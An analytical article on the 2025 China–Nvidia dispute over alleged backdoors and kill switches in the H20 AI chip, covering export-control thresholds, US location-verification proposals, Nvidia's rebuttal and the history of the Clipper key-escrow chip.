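# Nvidia's rejection of kill switches and China's 2025 backdoor accusations over the H20 chip

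## The H20 and the dispute of summer 2025

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for artificial intelligence (AI) chips, designed the H20 for sale in China. This data-centre chip is a less powerful version of the H100, which US export rules keep from Chinese buyers. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspicions that outsiders could track the H20 or turn it off remotely. Nvidia denied the charge the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer wrote that the company's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. By the end of the month, according to press reports, Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20.

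In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require checks that exported AI chips have not ended up with smugglers. The CAC cited such demands when it later summoned Nvidia. A check like this would be a *governance feature*, meaning a function in a chip or its software that lets someone other than the operator verify or restrict where the chip runs or what it does. No American law required one that summer, but Chinese officials treated the prospect as a reason to distrust the H20, which was already on sale.

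### A chip built to fit the rules

Two rounds of American export rules shaped the design of the H20. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100. The restrictions depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, since training a large AI model means splitting the work across many chips that must stay synchronised. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links to get under the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later BIS closed the gap with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS now looked at a chip's total processing performance,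 its performance density, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres.

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS controlled data-centre chips in the lower of the rule's two tiers if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

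The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which makes the density roughly 2.9. This puts the chip a little over one per cent below the 2,400 threshold and about nine per cent below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia must have designed it to fall just under both. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published about three weeks after BIS announced the rule, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures and reported that the company already had samples.

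How much weaker the H20 is than the H100 depends on the task. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* notes that the figure without sparsity is half that, and this lower figure is the one comparable to the H20's 148 trillion. The H20's memory figures below come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and its link speed comes from *The H20 Problem*, a paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip banned.

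| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 148 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Link to neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, which severely limits its use for training, the stage at which developers build a model by running enormous numbers of calculations. Arithmetic speed often matters less for inference, the running of a finished model. To produce each new word or fragment of a word, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends longer fetching than calculating. The H20 has about 19 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100, and Patel and colleagues put it more than 20 per cent ahead at running language models. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the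 US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, also from the Institute for Progress, likewise judged the H20 highly competitive for its price on some inference work, though badly degraded in processing power. Wccftech's headline figure of 28 per cent lower performance comes from a single synthetic test and is weak evidence either way.

Inference mattered less to making advanced models when BIS wrote its 2023 limits than it did by 2025. Developers had since begun using it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering. The H20 therefore became more useful while it still technically complied with the rule, and American critics noticed.

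### April to August 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) disclosed the notice in a securities filing and said the government's reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. (The Congressional Research Service's timeline places the control in May, but the filing is the more direct source.) Nvidia announced charges of $5.5 billion as a result (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

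The supercomputer worry rests on a calculation the Institute for Progress made that month. American rules count a system as a supercomputer if it can perform 200 thousand trillion single-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute put each H20 at 74 trillion, so about 2,700 chips would reach the threshold, and it estimated they would fill less than half the permitted space. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered around 1.3 million. To stay below the threshold, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 separate clusters, which no company would do for engineering reasons. The argument concerns what buyers would probably build, and the institute had only circumstantial evidence that one of them, Tencent, had already built such a cluster.

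Washington changed course in July. Late on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences "will be granted", Fortune (2025) reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also announced this on Chinese state television. Senior Democrats and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China objected. By the end of the month, Reuters was reporting that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. In August, BIS approved sales on terms that gave the United States 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

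On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, the CAC summoned the company and told it to explain the H20's security risks and hand over supporting material. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that this came days after American and Chinese negotiators had met for trade talks in Stockholm. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) carried the official account in English, including the regulator's claim, credited to unnamed American experts, that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, quotes Nvidia's reply that it does not have backdoors in its chips "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

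Nvidia gave a longer answer on 5 August, when David Reber Jr., its chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* on the company's blog. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Reber addressed Washington at least as much as Beijing, rejecting both the suspicion that such controls already existed and proposals to require them.

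On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and told readers they were free not to buy it. The account has no regulatory power, but observers of Chinese policy often read it for hints of official thinking. On 11 August, Gülen (2025) reported in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip “back doors” for China* that Nvidia was standing by its denial. News broke on 12 August that Chinese authorities had been sending firms notices over several weeks to discourage them from using the chip. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes these notices.

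On 21 August The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had told suppliers, including the packaging company Amkor and the memory maker Samsung, to halt work on the H20. Nvidia said only that it constantly manages its supply chain to suit market conditions. In Taiwan the next day, Huang said that Nvidia was discussing a successor to the H20 with the US government and that the decision was up to Washington, according to DW's *黄仁勋闪访台积电 称新款芯片出口中国将由华盛顿定夺*.

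### What a summons can lead to

The Chinese term for such a summons is *yuetan*, roughly "an arranged talk". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article published as the news broke, explains that Chinese law does not normally treat it as a penalty. Under the Cybersecurity Law, authorities at provincial level or above that discover significant security risks can summon a company's legal representative or whoever is chiefly responsible, and the company must then correct the problems. The CAC invoked this law along with the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which grant similar powers. The relevant article of the Cybersecurity Law refers to a "network operator", a term that does not quite fit Nvidia, which sells chips. A separate article covers suppliers that fail to fix or report defects in their products, with fines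 of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company and 100,000 yuan for the managers responsible.

A fine of that size would barely affect Nvidia. The danger was that a formal cybersecurity review might follow. Ministries in the review system can request one if they believe a product affects national security, and the request needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, went through such a review in 2023. The CAC announced it on 31 March and failed Micron's products on 21 May. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", chiefly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to stop buying from the company. The damage spread well beyond these buyers, as private firms not bound by the ruling also grew wary of Micron.

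By contrast, the Chinese government had taken no substantial action against Intel by the time the CAC summoned Nvidia, although an industry association with official backing had called for a review of Intel's products. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia at that point either. Geopolitechs wrote at the time that Nvidia had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator because trade relations had thawed, but that the risk of a review would stay high if Washington kept pressing for location checks. Customers choosing chips for a data centre that will run for years have to weigh that risk long before regulators make a decision.

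### Backdoors, kill switches and location checks

Both sides in the dispute conflated several ideas. The CAC classed both tracking and remote shutdown as backdoor risks, while Reber treated kill switches and backdoors as a single danger. These terms need to be distinguished before anyone can judge who was right.

A *backdoor* is a means of access or control that is hidden from the owner or bypasses the owner's consent. A *kill switch* lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. *Location verification* checks roughly where a chip is and leaves it running. In the version the Institute for Progress favours, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Geofencing* makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside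 a permitted area. A *mandate* is a legal duty to include a governance feature, rather than a chipmaker's own choice or a condition it sets for customers.

The owner of an ordinary smartphone knows about its "find my phone" function, can switch it on or off, and can use it to lock or erase the phone from another country. The phone can therefore be disabled remotely, but it has no kill switch under the definition above, because the owner gives the order. Nvidia relies on this distinction when it dismisses the comparison with chips, arguing that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. That seems right, but the distinction depends on who may give the order, and an engineer cannot always determine that from the device. The order to lock a phone usually travels through the manufacturer's servers, and the owner trusts the manufacturer not to send one uninvited. If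 the manufacturer kept the right to use it, the same mechanism would amount to a kill switch.

Suppose an engineer at a chip factory keeps a secret master key that opens every chip the factory ships. The owners do not know about the key and never agreed to it, so it is a backdoor under either half of the definition. Whether it is also a kill switch depends on what it opens. A key that only lets its holder read the chip's memory would help a spy but could not stop the chip from working. Publishing the key's existence would end the secrecy, but the owners still would not have consented. The US government did something similar in 1993 when it openly promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which officials could obtain the keys. Reber calls that arrangement a backdoor, as did most of its critics, even though the government had announced it.

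A location check that the law requires and the manual describes is hard to classify under the definition of a backdoor, and it is close to what the American legislators wanted. The check is disclosed and cannot switch anything off, but it is unclear whether the buyer consents to it. A buyer who reads the manual and pays for the chip has agreed to the check as people agree to terms of sale, but could not have bought the chip without it and may be unable to turn it off. An American official can call that consent, while a Chinese regulator can answer that a foreign legislature imposed the check and no Chinese user had a say. Both positions are arguable, and inspecting the chip would not settle the question. If the same law also required geofencing, it would be just as fully disclosed and consent would be at least as doubtful, but the chip would now contain a mechanism that could stop it from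 working.

Secrecy, consent and the power to disable a chip are therefore separate issues, and an answer about one does not settle the others. Nvidia's statement of 31 July, for example, denied backdoors that would let anyone reach or control a chip remotely. A disclosed check that only timed a chip's replies would not contradict that denial.

A chipmaker can develop governance features before any mandate exists, or it can wait. Developing them early might earn it favourable treatment at home, since the Institute for Progress proposed that chips without location features should face tighter export limits in countries where smuggling is common. It might also give a foreign regulator the evidence it wants. Nvidia's dispute in summer 2025 is the most prominent case for judging whether to build such features early, but it is an awkward one because the company was accused over functions it said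 it had never built.

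## The Chinese regulator's case against the H20

The CAC set out its case in four sentences on 31 July 2025. Its only specific evidence was what Americans had reportedly said: lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" functions in exported chips, and unnamed experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" as mature. The full translation by Geopolitechs contains no claim that anyone in China had taken apart or tested an H20.

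The three laws behind the summons require officials only to find a significant risk, not to establish a breach. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to a "network operator", a term that fits Nvidia awkwardly. Article 44 of the Data Security Law, which concerns risks in data processing, suits a chip seller better because it covers any "relevant organizations or individuals". Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers companies that process personal information, and officials can also require them to commission an outside audit. A company does not handle its customers' personal information merely by selling them chips, so this article seems to apply to the H20 only if the chip or its software sends such information back to Nvidia.

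The CAC demanded an explanation from Nvidia covering both "vulnerabilities and backdoors". It did not publicly specify which supporting materials it wanted, set a deadline or describe a test that the chip could pass. A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that an outsider can exploit, and complicated chips and drivers often have some. Nvidia's public reply that day concerned backdoors and remote control, so even a truthful denial did not answer the question about vulnerabilities.

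### From an American bill to a Chinese buyer's doubt

The CAC left most of its reasoning unstated, but state-linked commentary and people close to the regulator filled it in. At its strongest the argument runs as follows:

1. American lawmakers want exported chips to carry tracking functions.
2. American experts regard the technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature.
3. Nvidia, as an American company, must obey American law.
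4. A Chinese buyer therefore cannot rule out that someone in the United States can track or disable an H20, or will be able to later.

The CAC was right about the lawmakers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. On 5 August, after the summons and on the day Nvidia published its long denial, Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior American official on discussions about software or physical changes to chips to track their location.

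None of this had legal force, and heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) pointed out at the time that Congress had not passed the bill. The House version also dealt with location verification, which does not disable chips and fits the H20 poorly. Its sponsors wanted to find chips smuggled into China, whereas Nvidia itself sold the H20 there. Remote shutdown would suit the H20 better. Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which the CCTV-linked account published on 10 August, noted that almost all H20s go to China, so disabling them would cause no "collateral damage" elsewhere.

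The regulator's concern makes more sense if it is about the future. Chen reported, from sources close to the CAC, that the regulator feared the United States might one day threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia chips remotely, and that it wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. Chips installed in a data centre in 2025 will still be running if Congress passes a stricter law two years later, and Nvidia would have to obey that law. ThePrint found similar suspicion in Chinese online discussion, where people asked whether American export law might allow hidden controls in restricted products. The legal duty was hypothetical in 2025, but a buyer planning years ahead has some reason to consider it.

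Some Chinese experts argued that Nvidia's obedience to the law did not rule out a backdoor. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that American intelligence agencies could plant one without the manufacturer's cooperation. He said an agency had secretly altered the firmware of an American hard-disk company. (Firmware is the low-level software, supplied and signed by the maker, that starts and manages a device.) If Zhou is right, Nvidia could sincerely deny that its chips have a backdoor and still be wrong. But he offered no evidence that anyone had done this to the H20, and his reasoning applies equally to every American product a Chinese company buys.

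### The unnamed American experts

The CAC's statement did not identify its experts. Its most likely source is Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The article named one specialist, Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, who said that tracking would give a general, country-level location. Yuyuan Tantian later named Foster as the person who had called the technology mature. The CAC has not confirmed its source, so this remains an inference, but the subject and wording match closely.

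If the CAC was relying on Reuters, it overstated what Reuters had reported. Foster and the experts vouched for the tracking technology. Reuters added that location verification was not yet in broad use, although two people with direct knowledge said Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technologically more complex, and he spoke of asking chipmakers how they would implement such measures. The CAC nevertheless called both tracking and remote shutdown mature, and Chinese buyers had far more to fear from remote shutdown.

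Mature technology may also be absent from a given product. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that, according to James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the encryption key needed for location checks. The key alone does not reveal where a chip is, and a working system would still need a firmware update and trusted servers, perhaps 100 to 500 by one estimate, near the world's major data centres. A Chinese buyer might still dislike how few pieces were missing, especially as Nvidia writes the firmware.

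### What Yuyuan Tantian took from an American report

Yuyuan Tantian's article, the most detailed public version of the Chinese case, described several ways to build a backdoor into an H20. A circuit in the part of the chip that manages power could cut the supply, or push the voltage to an unstable level, after a set number of hours or at a certain temperature. Altered firmware could check the chip's location or licence at start-up and prevent it from running if the check failed. Instructions could also arrive with an update to CUDA, the Nvidia software developers use to program its chips. A specialist at Qianxin, a Chinese security company, told Yuyuan Tantian that a hardware backdoor was fairly easy to add during production but costly, and that software, alone or combined with hardware, offered more flexibility. The article described what a manufacturer could do, but reported no examination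 of an actual chip.

The account cited *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by name and relied heavily on it for evidence of American intentions. The report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed mechanisms on AI chips that would help enforce export controls.

| Subject | Yuyuan Tantian | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What chips already contain | Most of the functions needed, some of them not yet activated | Many of the features needed; current AI chips have some components of the proposed design but not all |
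| Operating licences | The maker stops renewing a chip's licence and the chip stops working | A security module blocks any chip without an up-to-date licence |
| Incentives for chipmakers | Relief from export controls for firms that install "backdoors" | Better access to export markets, possibly including lower-risk customers in China, for firms that add specified security features |
| Work still to do | Hardware that is missing could be added through allies who control the supply chain | Hardening against determined attackers, which would take 18 months to four years |

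The Chinese account of operating licences was accurate, though Yuyuan Tantian left out CNAS's insistence that its scheme needed no secret monitoring and no insecure "back doors". CNAS had in mind a disclosed system that protected users' privacy, but a licence that a manufacturer or regulator can decline to renew is still a kill switch, even if it is disclosed.

Yuyuan Tantian did not mention two CNAS passages that would have helped its argument more than some of those it used. In one, CNAS suggested that firmware updates could bring early versions of an operating licence to exported chips in the short term. In the other, it said that once a government had mandated the security features, they "need not be used immediately", which would give a Chinese official a strong reason to distrust dormant functions.

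Yuyuan Tantian mistakenly treated a proposal as an existing programme. It wrote that the United States had systematically designed the mechanism, but in January 2024 CNAS was still recommending that the White House set up a working group to get such features into chips. The article then connected the proposed incentives with Washington's decision to let the H20 back into China, and concluded that the decision raised significant concerns. Readers could easily infer that Nvidia had agreed to install a backdoor in return for its licences, but the article offered no evidence of such a deal. Nvidia had samples of the H20 in late 2023, before CNAS published the report, so the original hardware cannot have been a response to it, though later firmware could have been.

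The article also criticized the H20 for performing about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below the 0.5 trillion that China expects of energy-saving chips. Buyers can check the chip's efficiency themselves, but it has no bearing on whether the chip has a backdoor.

### The burden of proof

On 1 August, the day after the summons, a commentary called "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded that the company produce "convincing security proofs" to regain the market's trust, as InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* reported. The commentary compared protecting cybersecurity with protecting national territory. News organisations around the world attributed it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, whose printed commentaries can convey the leadership's views. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese official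 media, found that the newspaper had never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, a young editor on the commentary page, had written it for the paper's account on the Chinese social media app WeChat and presented a chatty video version. Bandurski read it as an officially tolerated attempt to unsettle Nvidia. It is therefore better evidence of pressure on the company than of a settled judgement by the leadership.

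Nvidia could not meet the demand if it was taken literally. Although an engineer can prove that a backdoor exists by operating it, no series of tests can show that a chip lacks every possible hidden function. Yuyuan Tantian gave the example of an H20 set to shut down after 500 hours of use. A laboratory that tested it for 400 hours would find nothing. Chinese companies had been buying H20s since late 2023, and 500 hours is only about three weeks, so chips with that timer would have started shutting down long before the summons. Ordinary use would not have exposed a longer timer or a circuit that waited for a signal.

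The H20 is also difficult to inspect from outside. Liu Xinran, a cybersecurity researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that Nvidia keeps most of the chip's design confidential and does not publish the source code of its key drivers and firmware, so Chinese engineers could not effectively verify the chip in a short time by reverse engineering it. These limits create uncertainty about whether the chip has a backdoor but are not evidence that it does. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, blurred this distinction. Wang cited the encrypted private data areas in Nvidia's chips, where a backdoor was technically possible, as grounds for writing that the company "may have already added" location tracking.

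The regulator has a good reply to the complaint that it was asking for the impossible. A buyer of equipment for a power grid or a government data centre does not have to presume the seller innocent, as a criminal court would. The seller knows the design and can open it to inspection, while the buyer bears the loss if the seller is wrong. So the buyer may reasonably ask for more than a denial, and may go elsewhere without proving anything. American officials have reasoned similarly about Chinese equipment. Asia Times recalled that the United States acted against Huawei's routers in 2019 over fears of backdoors.

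This argument is the strongest part of the Chinese case, but it justifies caution about a whole class of products more than an accusation against one of them. Nearly every advanced foreign chip has a confidential design and closed firmware. American AI chips differed because legislators were openly discussing how to track them, but this applied to Nvidia's other chips as well as the H20. A buyer who puts the burden of proof on the seller also has to say what would meet it. The CAC could have publicly asked for a review of the firmware's source code, or for a Chinese laboratory to test each update before customers installed it. These measures would not have proved that the chip had no backdoor, but they would have given Nvidia a specific test to pass or fail.

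### Trackers in server shipments

On 13 August, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report gave the Chinese side an example of real American tracking. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) attributed it to two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Agents hid the trackers in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves, according to Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025). Fortune (2025) added that some were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller, and that American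 investigators had used location trackers this way for decades, though rarely on chips.

Xinhua responded on 15 August with a commentary, "America turns chip trade into a surveillance game", which blamed the "instincts of a surveillance empire". Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025) covered it as part of the dispute over the H20.

Investigators added the trackers to particular boxes rather than using a function of the chips, and nothing in the reports indicated that the trackers could access a chip's data or turn it off. Their use supports Zhou's point that American agencies might tamper with hardware after it leaves the manufacturer, since the servers' owners had not agreed to carry them. It is also at most weak evidence against the charge that Nvidia's chips could already report their own locations. Investigators with access to such a function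 would have had less need to hide a phone-sized device in a crate, though they may have wanted to follow chips that nobody had switched on.

### No published finding

By December 2026 the CAC appears to have published neither evidence against the H20 nor a decision clearing it. Fudzilla's *Beijing gives Nvidia a kicking over H20 chip* (2025) noted five days after the summons that no proof had surfaced and that the regulator had not said whether anyone had run tests in China. A summons can lapse, and Chen gives the example of Walmart, which Chinese authorities summoned in March 2025 without taking further action. The CAC's silence could mean that Nvidia satisfied it in private, or that it lost interest once Chinese companies had other reasons to stop buying.

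Later Chinese commentary made a case for distrust that did not depend on a backdoor. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which analyzes the Chinese debate about Nvidia's stronger H200 chip, describes a December 2025 article in the state newspaper Economic Daily. The article argued that erratic American policy would keep Chinese firms worried about interrupted supplies and renewed scrutiny. This argument is easier to defend than the backdoor accusation, because Washington had halted H20 exports without warning in April 2025 and left companies that had planned around the chip exposed.

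Many Chinese buyers evidently still thought Nvidia's chips worth the risk. In November 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* relayed a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents, covering projects worth $3.2 billion. The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total includes both planned and completed purchases, and many projects relied on H100s and H200s, which American rules restricted.

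## Nvidia's case against kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia gave its fullest answer to the accusation in a post by David Reber on 5 August 2025. Devdiscourse's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* reported that the company published the post in both English and Chinese. Reber addressed both Beijing's suspicions and Washington's proposals by writing that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

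Reber named no lawmaker or bill. He attacked controls that could disable chips remotely "without user knowledge and consent", which was the most alarming version of what Washington was discussing. The nearest proposal was Bill Foster's, which Reuters had described in May. Foster wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but users would have known about these rules because they would have been in a public law. The Chip Security Act would not have required kill switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

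### The security argument

Reber began with "defence in depth", the security engineering principle of layering safeguards so that no single failure can bring down a system. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who can trigger it can stop every chip that responds to it.

How serious this is depends on the design. If chips shut down when they receive a signed order, a thief who copies the signing key can stop all of them at once. If chips run only while they hold a current licence, as in the CNAS proposal, a thief with the key could issue licences to keep chips running, but could not use the key to stop them. To do that, an attacker would have to block genuine renewals, perhaps by knocking the licence servers offline, and the chips would still run until their existing licences expired. The second design fails more slowly, but Reber's objection applies to both because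 each makes a great many chips depend on one key or one service.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) offers a partial reply by proposing thousands of independent "security blocks" in each chip, all of which an attacker would have to get past without damaging the chip. This would hinder an owner trying to unlock a chip, but Reber was worried about outsiders locking one. If all the blocks accept the same key, having thousands of them doesn't protect against someone who steals it. The paper also mentions requiring several parties to approve a chip's use. That would prevent any one party from authorising chips alone, but it could make it easier to stop chips from being used. If three out of five parties must approve, any three can stop the chips by refusing, and if all five must approve, any one can.

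Reber next claimed that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". His only historical support for this prediction was the Clipper chip. The prediction is plausible, because the ability to switch off a country's AI data centres would be very valuable. But Nvidia already guards secrets of this kind, such as the key it uses to sign its chips' firmware. A thief with that key could make malicious updates look genuine. Because customers decide when to install an update, they have a chance to notice that something is wrong, which they would not have with a remote shutdown order. Reber's heading, which calls such controls "always a bad idea", goes too far if it covers every centrally held secret, but a kill switch would add a new danger to those that Nvidia's customers already accept.

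Chips could also lock by accident, a problem Reber did not raise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which broadly favours such mechanisms, warns that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip wrongly locked itself once in 30 years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose nearly one a day, and in a training run the other chips might have to wait for it. The paper also says that giving regulators too much power to restrict chips could lead to misuse.

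Reber called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nobody can rewire a chip after selling it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) supports him, finding that robust security features are inherently hard to build into high-performance chips and that correcting flawed ones could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. But it also finds that most such chips appear to be designed without important precautions, such as having leading outside experts attack them, which weakens Reber's appeal to "independent validation" as part of the right way to secure a product.

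The objection that a control would be permanent is weaker for one in firmware, because the maker can revise it. Reber's own example of good practice is the industry's response to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, which it made less dangerous partly by updating the software on machines already in use. This would only partly reassure a Chinese buyer, because a manufacturer that can remove a control with an update can also add one.

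The post also warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". CSIS, a Washington think tank that doubts the value of controls built into chips, draws a parallel with the American F-35 fighter in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 partly because they worried about US control through its software, but also because of rising costs and a wish for independence. CSIS counts the H20 dispute as another example of a backlash against embedded security features, but nobody has shown that the H20 had any. The dispute is better evidence that suspicion alone can damage a chipmaker. Nvidia was accused even without such a feature, though including one would have given the CAC something concrete to cite.

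Finally, Reber wrote that established law "wisely requires companies to fix vulnerabilities — not create them". He did not name a law, but China's Cybersecurity Law does penalise suppliers that leave defects unrepaired. He added that this policy had been "universally held and beyond question" until recently, but his own account of the Clipper chip contradicts that.

Reber's argument also assumes that a kill switch is a vulnerability. Supporters of a kill switch would call it a function, and a flaw only if the wrong people could operate it. For Chinese customers, those people were the American government. Even a kill switch that no hacker could break into would have left these customers exposed, perhaps more so, because they could not have broken it either. Reber's warnings about hackers therefore addressed the risk that Washington might lose control of a switch it had built, but not Beijing's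 fear that Washington would keep control.

### How the Clipper chip worked and why it failed

The Clipper chip is the main historical example in Reber's post. In the early 1990s American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, and the government made clear that it would not grant one for encryption its agencies could not break. In April 1993 it offered to let companies freely export products that used the Clipper chip, because officials could obtain its keys. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who was then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device in 1992. The government, worried about losing wiretaps, persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and in return promised to buy a significant number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

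The arrangement was called *key escrow*, because agencies held copies of the users' keys. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two escrow agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was of any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on an 80-bit session key, which the chips used to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip sent a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all the chips shared.
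4. Investigators tapping the line opened the block with the family key and read the serial number. They obtained the two shares from the agencies, combined them into the unit key, recovered the session key and listened to the call.

A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a valid block, so that users could not leave the block out. But it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key inside was genuine. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze experimented on a sample card from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system. He found that a user could keep submitting made-up blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about as many attempts as there were possible checksums. The user then had Clipper's strong encryption, while investigators who opened the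 block found nothing they could use. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in 1994.

The government played down the discovery. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* of 2 June 1994, NIST, the federal standards agency, quoted Blaze's draft to point out that his methods exposed nobody's messages. Blaze also wrote in the draft that the search added 28 minutes to the start of a call, far too long for a telephone conversation. NIST argued that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would use a different device.

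The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let the chip's own users defeat government wiretaps, but opponents of chip controls have since misdescribed it. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* claims that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Reber's version, in which flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, is vaguer but leaves a similar impression.

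Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even without the flaw. A growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. Clipper also required special hardware just as ordinary software was starting to encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. Critics asked why anyone should trust a secret NSA algorithm, and why criminals would choose encryption the government had announced it could read. Only AT&T made a full product based on the system. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules and given up.

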